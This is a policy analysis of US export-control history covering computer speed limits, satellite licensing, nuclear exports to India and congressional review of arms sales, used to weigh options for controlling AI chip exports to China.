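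Commerce completed checks after delivery for only 104 of the 390 exports in the first year, or 27 percent, and almost two-thirds of the unchecked exports had gone to China. Beijing allowed no such checks before June 1998, when it signed an agreement that covered only some later sales. All 104 checks were favorable, but another, still under way, found that a distributor had apparently resold two computers to a military user. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that more than 700 checks in China were outstanding and that the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit. By then, some of those computers were slow enough that Commerce no longer controlled them. An amendment of October 1999 had tied the checks to the notice level, so each later increase in that level also reduced the number of new exports that Commerce had to check.

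### Whether the wait made a difference

The case for the wait is that it made the executive branch explain its decisions and gave others time to examine the explanations. The law listed three subjects that each report had to cover, so GAO could check the reports against the list. The long wait let it do so before the decision took effect. GAO published its criticism of the July 1999 increase about eleven weeks before the new level took effect, and its criticism of the August 2000 increase about ten weeks before. With the shorter wait, it testified on the January 2001 increase five days before the new level took effect and published its study of the 2002 increase five months after.

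The argument against the 1997 law is that every increase in the limits took effect. The 180-day wait began when Congress received a report, even if the report did not cover the required subjects, and neither Congress nor a court blocked a new limit because the analysis was missing. Congress received GAO's first critical report in November 1999 and shortened the wait less than a year later. Meanwhile, exporters had to file notices for computers that buyers could assemble from parts sold on the open market.

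This second reading fits the increases of 1999 and 2000 better than the one in 2002. The early increases followed processors that were already on sale or about to be, and a longer wait would have kept little from a determined buyer. In 2002 only one company made the servers in question, and Commerce had received 16 license applications in the previous year for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS. The 2002 increase was optional, and it was the only one that GAO's evidence came too late to affect.

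Besides imposing a wait, the law kept in place a control that a president wanted to end, and it kept China and Russia on the list of covered countries, even as the speed limit rose. In January 2001 Clinton said he favored ending export controls on high-performance computers altogether, but he kept them because the 1997 act required them, and he recommended that the next administration seek the act's repeal. In May 2003 the House defeated an amendment to repeal it by 217 votes to 207.

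Congress could also have frozen the limit at 2,000 MTOPS, as the proposal now before it would freeze chip thresholds. By 2004 most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the frozen limit would have required a notice and a check after delivery for almost every office computer American companies sold to China.

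## Satellite exports under a 1998 law, and its partial repeal

In the fall of 1998, about a year after it set the computer limits, Congress put commercial satellites on the list of military goods and took away the president's power to remove them. A president could raise the computer speed limit after a waiting period, but loosening the satellite controls required a new act of Congress, which did not become law until January 2013.

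### From the State Department to Commerce

The United States keeps two main export lists. The State Department licenses weapons and other items on the US Munitions List, under the Arms Export Control Act and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department licenses dual-use items. Communications satellites started on the munitions list. The government moved some commercial satellites to Commerce in 1993 and the more militarily sensitive ones in 1996. In June 1998 GAO told Congress that the change had reduced the Defense Department's influence over licenses and ended the requirement to notify Congress.

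The change mattered most for China, which launched foreign satellites commercially. China's Long March rockets are closely related to its intercontinental missiles, so advice that made the rockets more reliable might also improve the missiles. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, Congress barred American satellites from Chinese rockets unless the president found that a waiver was in the national interest. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service history of the dispute (Kan, 2003).

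### Two failed launches

In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded with a satellite built by the American company Hughes on board. Hughes spent months investigating the failure with Chinese engineers. A Pentagon review later found that the company had shown them serious flaws in how they calculated the forces on the rocket's nose cone. A single Commerce Department licensing officer had approved the release of Hughes's report without consulting the State or Defense Departments.

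In February 1996 another Long March rocket exploded, carrying a satellite built by Loral, another American company. Chinese investigators blamed a bad solder joint in the guidance system, and insurers wanted outsiders to confirm the finding. A Loral executive chaired a committee of satellite companies, including Hughes, that met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing. The committee gave the Chinese its report before anyone had asked the State Department. Loral reported the lapse to the government that May.

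The affair became public in April 1998, when *The New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. Two months earlier, Clinton had issued a waiver for another Loral satellite, although the department had cautioned that doing so could damage a prosecution. Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. The department's campaign finance investigators reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the decision.

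Congressional investigators disagreed about how much harm the companies had done. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that both had helped China improve its missile capabilities. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that China had put American technology into the missiles it had already deployed, and thought help from other foreign sources probably mattered more, but it also concluded that the information could improve China's future missiles.

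Neither company faced criminal charges. In January 2002 Loral agreed to a $20 million civil settlement without admitting wrongdoing. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in March 2003 and acknowledged that such help could aid missile development. Both totals included money for the companies' own compliance programs.

The 1996 transfer to Commerce explains little of this. The Hughes episode reflects badly on Commerce, but it took place before the transfer. Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* pointed out that Loral's review also came before it. Loral's main fault was that it did not apply for a license at all.

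### What Congress enacted

On May 20, 1998, the House added a series of China amendments to the annual defense authorization bill. It voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China and 414 to 7 to keep Americans out of investigations of Chinese launch failures. The House bill also returned satellite licensing to the State Department. The Senate's version contained no satellite restrictions. In September, negotiators for the two chambers kept the transfer to the State Department but dropped the export ban. Clinton signed the act on October 17, although he said he "strongly opposed" the transfer.

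The White House then reportedly drafted an executive order that would have kept a role for Commerce, perhaps including a right to appeal State's decisions. In December the chairmen of six congressional committees warned Clinton against "direct contravention" of the law. In the plan it sent to Congress in January 1999, the State Department said no order was needed. The plan allowed Commerce to comment on applications and gave Defense a veto that Commerce could not appeal. The transfer took effect on March 15, 1999. A State Department rule in the Federal Register (1999) exempted licenses Commerce had already issued and applications exporters had already filed.

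The central provision, section 1513 of U.S. Congress' *Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999*, moved "all satellites and related items" from the dual-use list to the munitions list, regardless of any other law. For every other dual-use product, the president could decide which list applied. The provision limited only the loosening of satellite controls, since officials could still refuse any satellite license without asking Congress.

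The act still allowed Chinese launches under presidential waivers, but it required the president to send Congress a detailed justification for each waiver. The president also had to certify, before any export of missile equipment or technology to China, that the export would not harm American launch companies or measurably improve China's missiles and rockets. Clinton certified this in May 1999 for fuel and separation systems used with the Iridium satellites. Khawam cites the act's transfer of satellite licensing to the State Department as a precedent for the chip bills, because Congress used it to reverse a president's loosening of controls.

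Attempts to undo the law soon followed, including a May 2000 bill from Representative Sam Gejdenson to return satellites to Commerce. In August 2001 the House International Relations Committee approved a similar proposal from California representatives Howard Berman and Dana Rohrabacher. It would have left satellites bound for Chinese rockets under State. The Armed Services Committee deleted the proposal in March 2002, and the full House never voted on it.

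### What the law cost

The munitions rules still apply to American parts after they are built into foreign products. A European company that built a satellite with one listed American component needed the U.S. government's permission to resell it. The dual-use rules usually allow such a resale without permission if controlled American parts make up less than 25 percent of the product's value. Some foreign manufacturers responded to the munitions rules by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free".

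The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) surveyed 3,780 organizations, and 128 of them said that export controls had helped create foreign competitors. One company gave up a sale of magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier because it could not tell whether the rules covered the magnets. Another described a foreign satellite maker that developed an ITAR-free model so that its customers could use Chinese rockets.

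The same assessment cites the figure most often used against the law, a fall in the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. This comparison overstates the law's effect because the earlier period was unusually good for American manufacturers, with American companies launching large fleets of low-orbit satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar phone networks. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) found that the American share of commercial communications satellites had fallen 20 percent since 1999, but only 10 percent for satellites in geostationary orbit, which excludes the phone fleets.

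Worldwide demand also shrank, from 40 commercial launches in 1998 to 16 in 2001, according to Kan's figures. A smaller market explains lower sales but not, by itself, a lower market share, so weak demand does not rule out the law as a cause. Companies told the Air Force that export controls were the biggest barrier to selling abroad, followed by foreign governments' and companies' preference for their own domestic suppliers.

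Estimates of lost sales vary widely. Companies in the Air Force study reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, equal to about a sixth of the $13.6 billion they sold abroad. They mainly blamed slow processing, as officials had denied fewer than 1 percent of their munitions license applications. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, more than three times as much per year, according to Space War's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). Both figures come from companies that wanted looser rules, and neither can be used to determine which customers would have bought American satellites under Commerce licensing.

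The law probably reduced American manufacturers' market share, but by much less than the full fall from 63 to 41 percent. The evidence is stronger for component makers than for satellite builders, because foreign buyers gave a direct reason for avoiding American components. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* also concluded that the law had encouraged foreign rivals at American expense.

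The government eventually made many of the industry's arguments itself. In 2009 Congress ordered a report from the Departments of Defense and State. Their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that listing ordinary communications satellites as munitions brought "no noticeable benefit to national security". In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 license applications for satellite parts going to 36 close partners. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions and 4 percent with conditions, and denied or returned 0.3 percent.

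The departments also complained that the 1998 act required monitoring in the wrong places. The Pentagon had to monitor launches outside allied countries, at the manufacturer's expense. In Russia, the manufacturer had to guard a custom-built table that had held the satellite, even after workers had moved the satellite to the rocket. But the act did not require monitoring when American and Russian engineers discussed how to adapt a Russian engine for an American rocket, though those discussions carried a greater risk of passing on useful knowledge.

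### Keeping satellites off Chinese rockets

Supporters of the law could point to the halt in presidential approvals for Chinese launches. Presidents had granted waivers for Chinese launches in seven of the ten years from 1989 to 1998, but by 2012 no president had approved one under the law for any satellite licensed as a munition. Four American satellites did go up on Chinese rockets in December 1998 and June 1999, under approvals that predated the transfer.

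In 2001, for example, a Hong Kong company partly owned by the Chinese state ordered the Apstar-5 satellite from Loral, planning to launch it on a Long March rocket. Loral later bought half of the satellite, and the two owners booked a launch with California-based Sea Launch, presumably because they lacked a license to send it to China.

The departments added other evidence in the law's favor. Pentagon staff had monitored more than 100 launches since 1999 and knew of no unauthorized transfer of technology. China had tried to buy a working set of European imaging satellites, and the munitions rules stopped the sale because the satellites contained American technology.

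The launch record does not show that the munitions listing caused the change. The ban on Chinese launches dated from the Tiananmen sanctions and would also have covered satellites licensed by Commerce. From September 2001, separate sanctions over missile sales to Pakistan and other countries blocked satellite exports to China, whichever department licensed them. In February 1999, before the transfer took effect, the Clinton administration refused Hughes a large Chinese satellite sale that Commerce supported but State and Defense opposed.

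The munitions listing's clearest contribution was to stop foreign companies from putting dual-use American parts into satellites launched from China, which the Tiananmen sanctions did not do. This control worked at least until foreign makers learned to build satellites without those parts.

Monitoring probably helped too, but the departments' explanation of the earlier leaks is doubtful. They wrote that no American monitors had been present because Commerce had licensed the launches. But in 1998 Pentagon officials identified three unmonitored launches, and the launch that destroyed Loral's satellite was not among them.

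China's space program advanced despite the controls. China launched 15 rockets in 2010, one more than the United States. The departments noted this progress but argued that China would have gained more with legal access to American equipment.

### The 2013 change

The departments asked Congress to give the president back the power to decide which list applied to satellites. They attached draft regulations to their report so legislators could see the replacement rules before voting. They admitted that the satellites they wanted to move could give less experienced countries basic military communications or imaging. But other countries already sold similar equipment, and the departments thought Commerce licenses could manage the remaining risk.

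The House included the change in its defense authorization bill in May 2012, though The Space Review reported that some in the industry doubted it would become law that year. President Obama signed the final act on January 2, 2013, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*. The act repealed the 1998 requirement but did not take any satellite off the munitions list. SpaceNews reported that the president first had to determine that removing an item served national security, and had to notify Congress.

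The act also kept an effective ban on exports of satellites and their parts to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. That ban covered indirect transfers through other countries, according to *Satellite Controls* (Liang, 2012). State and Commerce proposed new lists on May 24, 2013, and final rules followed in 2014.

Under the departments' 2012 draft, a European company could resell a satellite with a little American content to most of the world without a US license. To sell the same satellite to China, it would need a license even if the only American part were a single connector designed for satellites, and officials would deny it by default.

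## Nuclear exports: an independent regulator and a reversal that took three years

In the satellite law, Congress chose which department would issue licenses, but the officials who issued them still worked for the president. Twenty years earlier, Congress had gone further for nuclear reactors and fuel. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 10, 1978 amended the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 so that the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could license an export only if the export met criteria set in law. When Congress created the five-member NRC in 1974, the Supreme Court still allowed laws that barred presidents from dismissing such commissioners over policy.

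### Who decides on a reactor or a shipment of fuel

The State Department first consults other departments and tells the NRC, normally within 60 days, whether the executive branch thinks the export would harm American security. If the executive branch thinks it would not, the commissioners then decide for themselves whether the export meets the legal criteria.

*Criteria governing United States nuclear exports*, a section of the U.S. Code, lists six criteria. The buyer's country must accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on the exported material, which are inspections and record checks. It must guard the material properly and not use it in a nuclear explosive. It needs American consent to pass the material to another country or to reprocess it, which means separating plutonium from used fuel. The last criterion extends these conditions to anything the buyer makes with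 sensitive American technology.

*Additional export criterion and procedures*, a section of the U.S. Code, sets a further export test for countries that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize as nuclear powers. They must accept safeguards at all their peaceful nuclear facilities, including those with no American equipment. Congress gave existing customers up to two years to comply with this "full-scope" requirement. It also barred exports to any such country that exploded a nuclear device after March 10, 1978, unless the president waived the ban.

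If the commissioners cannot find that a sale meets the criteria, they must publish their reasons, with any dissents, and send the application to the president. According to U.S. Code's *Export licensing procedures* (2010), the president may then authorize the sale by executive order if he determines that refusing it would seriously harm American nonproliferation goals or otherwise endanger national security. He must explain to Congress why he is overriding the commission. He can also step in if the commission takes more than about 120 days, so commissioners cannot block a sale by delaying their decision.

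The order then waits for 60 days of congressional session. The 1978 act let the two chambers cancel it in that time by a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has needed either his signature or a veto override. Unlike the 1997 computer law, the act guaranteed a route to a vote. According to the House Manual's *Statutory Legislative Procedures*, a committee loses control of the matter after 45 days, any member can then move to take it up, and debate lasts at most ten hours.

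### Tarapur, 1978 to 1980

American companies had built two reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. Under a 1963 agreement the United States promised to supply all their fuel, and India promised to use no other. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, and it refused full-scope safeguards.

President Carter used the override almost as soon as it was created. On April 27, 1978 he authorized a shipment of 7,638 kilograms of uranium that the NRC had not licensed, and the House voted 227 to 181 against blocking it, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Uranium Export to India* (1978). In March 1979 the commission approved another shipment itself. John Ahearne, later its chairman, voted for it because India's government under Morarji Desai had turned away from nuclear explosions.

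By 1980 Indira Gandhi was prime minister and had not ruled out further nuclear explosions. The NRC had seven Indian applications before it, two for fuel and five for spare parts. Its commissioners had asked the State Department in August 1979 how the change of leadership in India affected the case, and waited almost nine months for an answer. The department recommended approval and let them know that Carter was ready to authorize the sale if they refused.

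The commissioners refused anyway on May 16, 1980, by a vote of 4 to 0, and the absent fifth member indicated that he agreed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) based the decision largely on a deadline. The State Department argued that the grace period covered both fuel applications, because India's agent had filed them before September 10, 1979 and had reasonably expected to ship before March 10, 1980. The commissioners replied that Congress had meant the requirement to fall like a "guillotine" on a fixed date, a description that Joseph Nye, a State Department official, had given Congress in 1977. The commission's lawyers added that the department seemed to have changed its reading of the law since then.

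The commissioners said their decision was not a recommendation for or against the sale. But one of them, Victor Gilinsky, pointed out in a separate opinion that India already had enough fuel to last until early 1983. He predicted that a waiver would gravely weaken the law because other countries would ask for the same treatment.

On June 19 Carter authorized all seven exports, including 39,718 kilograms of uranium. Carter (1980) told Congress in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* that a refusal might let India claim that the United States had broken the 1963 agreement, which would free India to reprocess the American fuel it already held. He also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He insisted that the applications fell within the grace period, so his order would set no precedent.

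After the commission's refusal, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, warned him in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that it would almost certainly make winning over Congress less likely and more difficult. Carter then lost in the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to TIME's *Carter Pulls One Out*. On September 18 the full House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments. On September 24, after Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, the Senate rejected the same resolution by 46 votes to 48, as the Office of the Historian records, and the sale survived.

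Carter won because his opponents needed a majority in both chambers. If the act had required Congress to approve an override, the House vote alone would have stopped him, though some members might have voted differently if the outcome had depended on the House.

Gilinsky's prediction did not come true for India. The 1978 act cut off American nuclear exports to India for decades after 1980, but the Tarapur reactors still got fuel, first from France and later from China and Russia. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

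The case is good evidence for an independent licensing body, even though the commission lost. If the State Department had issued the licenses, its reading of the deadline would have settled the matter without a public dispute. Because the NRC refused, the president had to take personal responsibility for the sale, and his opponents in Congress could cite a unanimous legal finding against the sale.

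### The agreement with India, 2005 to 2008

On July 18, 2005, President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they would seek "full civil nuclear energy cooperation". American law was an obstacle because India still refused full-scope safeguards and had tested nuclear weapons after 1978. The rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries that the United States had helped create in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion, were another. Its members had required full-scope safeguards since 1992 and could make an exception only by consensus.

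The dates and votes below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* and its 2007 edition.

| Date | Step | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| July 18, 2005 | Bush and Singh announce the plan | The two leaders |
| December 18, 2006 | Bush signs an act letting him waive parts of the Atomic Energy Act for India | House, 330 to 59; Senate, unanimous consent |
| July 27, 2007 | The two governments announce the text of an agreement | The two governments |
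| August 1, 2008 | The IAEA's board approves safeguards for India's civilian facilities | Consensus |
| September 6, 2008 | The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempts India from its rule | Consensus of 45 governments |
| October 8, 2008 | Bush signs an act approving the agreement | House, 298 to 117; Senate, 86 to 13 |
| December 6, 2008 | The agreement enters into force | Both governments |

Bush wanted this change from the start, but getting it into law took more than three years. BIS, by comparison, reopened H200 sales 38 days after the president announced them. One of the 2006 act's seven conditions also required the suppliers' group to agree by consensus before the United States could trade with India, so under American law any other member could have stopped him.

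Indian politics also caused some of the delay. For about a year after July 2007, Singh's government held back because it depended on Communist and other left-wing parties that opposed the agreement. They withdrew their support in July 2008, and Singh narrowly survived a confidence vote. The IAEA's board, the suppliers' group and Congress then gave their approval within ten weeks.

That final rush weakened some of the safeguards. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which held out longest in the suppliers' group, were among the members that wanted trade to end automatically if India tested another weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, they settled for a reference to India's existing promises after three days of American pressure. The consensus rule, which had protected the embargo, now protects the exemption, because a single member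 could block a decision to cut off trade after a test.

Congress also set aside its own rules. The 2006 act had promised members 30 days to study the agreement before they began considering it, but the House voted 17 days after Bush submitted it. Bush had certified that India had filed a list of its civilian facilities with the IAEA, but an agency spokesperson said India had not yet done so. Congress dealt with the discrepancy by writing a looser test into the act approving the agreement. A majority in a later Congress can vote away a waiting period that an earlier Congress imposed.

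The need for consent did produce some results. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, up from six. The House committee chairman, Howard Berman, supported a quick vote only after Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice promised to press for a ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2011 the suppliers' group agreed to make treaty membership a condition of such sales.

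The administration defended the reversal by arguing that decades of isolation had failed to change India's policy, and that India had a fairly good record of not spreading nuclear technology. Critics answered that India would get civilian nuclear trade without giving up its nuclear weapons, while other countries had given theirs up to get it. They also feared that China would use the exception to justify selling reactors to Pakistan, and China did apparently agree to build two more there. As of June 2012, American companies had not begun nuclear trade with India, partly because an Indian law made suppliers liable for accidents. A French company had already delivered uranium.

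### Could an independent commission license chips?

No one appears to have proposed such a commission in 2025 or 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), a leading chip proposal, would add a license requirement to ECRA, which BIS already administers. The nearest idea concerns AI models instead of exports. In July 2026, Claims Journal (2026) reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop, for a regulator to vet the safety of AI models. The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, much as the brokerage industry's own regulator does.

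A chip commission could not closely examine every sale. The NRC had seven Indian applications to decide in the spring of 1980, while companies have asked BIS to approve 3.4 million chips for China alone. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a draft rule that would have required American permission for nearly all AI chip exports worldwide. But the nuclear law already allows the NRC to make one finding for several similar exports to the same country, and a chip commission could do the same. It could also review only sales to countries of concern, where a few large companies place most of the orders.

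Technical change is a harder problem. Congress has not changed the substance of the six nuclear criteria since 1978, while the computer speed limit it wrote in 1997 was out of date in less than two years. The nuclear criteria have lasted because they concern what the buyer does with the goods, and because uranium enriched to 2.7 percent is the same material now as it was in 1980. A chip law could likewise ask who will use the chips, whether inspectors can see them and whether the buyer may pass them on. But someone would still have to decide every year or so which chips are powerful enough to need a license. Chips also have no equivalent of the IAEA, so a commission might never be able to approve a sale to China if it insisted on inspections there, and would have little to check if it accepted buyers' certifications instead.

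Secret intelligence would matter a great deal in chip licensing, because the main questions about a Chinese buyer are its ties to the military and its record of diverting goods. Under the nuclear law, the State Department supplies its judgment and data, and the commissioners can ask for more. The long wait for an answer in 1979 and 1980 shows the weakness of relying on another department. It also shows that commissioners can hold up a license until they get a reply, although the president's power to step in limits for how long.

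The most serious objection to an independent export regulator has been constitutional since June 29, 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Six justices held that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will, and they overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which independent agencies had rested. The majority did not decide whether the same rule applies to the Federal Reserve or to bodies that exercise no executive power. A commission that grants and refuses export licenses would very probably fall into neither category.

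The NRC had already lost much of its independence. Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. Hanson was the first commissioner any president had fired, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, and he did not challenge the decision. Camacho (2026) reported in *How the NRC lost its independence* that the White House had also begun reviewing all the commission's draft rules. If a case like Tarapur arose now, the president could replace the commissioners before they voted.

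In *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), law professor Jud Mathews argues that the commission's legal duties survive and that courts can still enforce them. This gives nuclear safety some protection, but similar duties would protect chip controls much less because ECRA rules out most lawsuits over licenses. Congress would have to allow such suits and find someone with both standing and a reason to sue.

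A commission might also do little to make chip controls last. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission warned that mass dismissals of commissioners could become normal with each change of administration. In that case, a chip commission would change its policy at the same times as BIS.

Other parts of the 1978 design do not depend on job protection. Congress could fix criteria for chip sales in law, require BIS to publish a written finding on each large sale to China, and allow a sale that failed the criteria only if the president signed an order and sent it to Congress. The officials writing those findings would still work for the president, and few would be likely to refuse a sale he had already announced.

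## Congressional review in use: arms sales and Russia sanctions

The 1978 nuclear law gave Congress 60 days to cancel a president's decision to export. Congress has used a similar procedure far more often for weapons. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the president must tell Congress about a large arms sale and wait before completing it. In 2017 Congress extended the idea to sanctions by requiring the president to submit for its review plans to relax sanctions on Russia.

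### Which arms sales Congress reviews

A foreign government can buy American weapons from the US government or directly from a manufacturer that holds a State Department license. Above certain values, both kinds of sale require advance notice to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) gives the current thresholds:

| | NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand | All other buyers |
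|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 15 days | 30 days |
| Major defense equipment | $25 million | $14 million |
| Other defense articles and services | $100 million | $50 million |
| Design and construction (government sales only) | $300 million | $200 million |
| Firearms (licensed commercial sales only) | $1 million | $1 million |

The notice goes to the Speaker of the House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The periods are in calendar days and keep running while Congress is in recess.

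Congress set the $14 million and $50 million thresholds in 1981 and has not adjusted them for inflation, so its review has gradually reached sales that are smaller in real terms, much as the 1997 computer limit came to cover ordinary machines. In July 2025 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 27 to 23, along party lines, to raise the thresholds (Shetty 2025, *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight*). The old thresholds still applied in March 2026. By then the same committee had voted 42 to 2 for a bill that copies the arms-sale process for AI chips.

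BIS already handles some of these notices. The government moved some military equipment from the munitions list to the Commerce Control List, and Congress kept the notice requirement for any major defense equipment in that group. BIS must also notify Congress before it licenses certain exports of semiautomatic firearms worth $4 million or more.

A member who wants to stop a sale introduces a joint resolution of disapproval, which blocks the sale if it becomes law. In the Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee normally has ten days to act. After that, any senator who supports the resolution can move to bring it to the floor, where debate lasts at most ten hours. Opponents cannot filibuster it, so it can pass the Senate with a simple majority. The arms-sale law gives House members no similar way to take a resolution from a committee that ignores it, although the nuclear law does.

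### The confidential review and holds

Most of the bargaining takes place before the formal notice. In February 1976 the Defense Department promised in a letter to Senator Hubert Humphrey to give Congress classified early warning of large sales. Since 2012 the State Department has run a "tiered review", in which it informs the two committees 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. Committee staff can ask for classified briefings on who will use the weapons and why the administration wants to sell them.

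The chair or the senior minority member of either committee can place a hold, an informal objection that delays the formal notice. A hold has no legal force, but the State Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the department "generally will not" send a formal notice while one is in place.

Khawam argues that the practice has lasted because both branches benefit from it. The executive avoids a public fight that could embarrass the buyer and gives Congress less reason to pass stricter laws. Members of Congress can influence a sale without winning votes in both chambers.

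A hold can also win concessions from the buyer. For more than a year, committee leaders refused to clear a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey. The State Department sent the formal notice in January 2024, after Turkey had ratified Sweden's entry into NATO. But a hold also lets one legislator delay a sale to an ally indefinitely and in private, for reasons the public may never learn.

### Why blocking a sale takes two-thirds of both chambers

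Congress first gave itself power over arms sales in 1974, when it let the two chambers stop a sale by concurrent resolution. The nuclear law later gave them a similar power. Many laws of the period contained such "legislative vetoes", and some let a single chamber act alone.

The Supreme Court struck down these vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* on June 23, 1983. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge let him remain, but the House overruled the judge by passing a resolution on its own. The Court held 7–2 that the resolution was legislation because it changed Chadha's legal rights, so it had to pass both chambers and go to the president. Two weeks later the Court extended the ruling to vetoes passed by both chambers but not sent to the president.

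In his dissent, Justice Byron White pointed out that nearly 200 laws contained such vetoes. He argued that without them, Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing its power to the executive. ECRA resembles the second choice because it grants broad power to BIS.

In early 1986 Congress changed the arms-sale law so that blocking a sale requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president who has proposed a sale will normally veto a resolution against it, so opponents need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If every member votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, compared with 218 and 51 before *Chadha*. The president can therefore save a sale with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

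Congress could reverse the advantage by requiring a joint resolution of approval before a sale goes ahead. A majority in either chamber could then stop the sale by voting no, as the House might have done with the Tarapur fuel in 1980, and the president would have nothing to veto. This would be consistent with *Chadha*, because Congress would be acting through an ordinary law.

### About 300 resolutions, and no sale blocked

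None of the resolutions against arms sales since 1974 has blocked a sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* counts 172 concurrent and 102 joint resolutions, and Khawam puts the total at about 300.

Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in two disputes over sales to Saudi Arabia, one before *Chadha* and one after. In October 1981 the House voted to stop President Reagan from selling AWACS radar planes and other equipment. Reagan then gave Congress written commitments about the sale, and the Senate rejected the resolution by 52 votes to 48. If three senators had switched their votes, the resolution would have blocked the sale.

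In April 1986 Reagan proposed to sell the Saudis 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, and 200 launchers for shoulder-fired Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, with 600 reloads. The Senate voted 73 to 22 and the House 356 to 62 to block the sale. Under the rule that applied in 1981, those votes would have stopped it. Reagan vetoed the resolution on May 21 and dropped the Stingers from the package the same day. On June 5 the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of two-thirds. At least seven senators who had voted against the original package did not vote to override, so giving up the Stingers may well have saved the rest of the sale.

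### Emergency declarations

The president can skip the waiting period by stating that an emergency requires an immediate sale "in the national security interests of the United States". He must give Congress a detailed justification, but the sale does not depend on Congress accepting it.

In 2018 Senator Robert Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, placed a hold on guided bombs for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because of civilian deaths in Yemen. On May 24, 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency covering 22 transfers to those two countries and Jordan. The transfers included an agreement to make parts for guided bombs in Saudi Arabia, which is hard to call urgent. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 transfers, and the House passed three of them. Trump vetoed the three in July, and no attempt to override him won more than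 46 votes in the Senate.

Administrations of both parties have used the power since then. The list below comes from the Congressional Research Service and, for May 2026, from Legis1, a site that covers Congress.

| Date | Secretary of state | Buyers | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022, April and May 2024 | Antony Blinken | Ukraine | Ammunition, support for air-defense missiles, rocket launchers |
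| December 2023, twice | Antony Blinken | Israel | Tank and artillery ammunition |
| February 2025 | Marco Rubio | Israel | Bombs, guidance kits and bulldozers |
| March 2026 | Marco Rubio | Israel, United Arab Emirates, Jordan, Kuwait | Bombs, radars, air-to-air missiles, aircraft support |
| May 2026 | Marco Rubio | Israel, United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar | Guided rockets, air-defense systems |

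Legis1 concludes that the emergency declaration has become routine. The sales to Ukraine are the best argument for keeping it, since a country under invasion may not be able to wait 30 days for ammunition. That argument does not apply to chips for China. Khawam sees no plausible emergency in which the United States would have to send advanced chips to an adversary.

An administration can also ignore a hold without declaring an emergency. In February 2025 the Trump administration formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel while Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was still objecting. Opponents could then try to block the sales only through a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The same month, the administration added 10,000 artillery rounds to a sale that Blinken had made under an emergency declaration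 in December 2023.

### Sales that changed without a successful vote

Congress has influenced arms sales even though every resolution has failed. The Congressional Research Service finds that strong opposition has changed the timing and content of some sales and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others. Reagan's commitments on the AWACS planes and the dropped Stingers are two examples. In 1985 Congress passed a law that required Reagan to certify, before the planes were delivered, that the AWACS commitments had been met.

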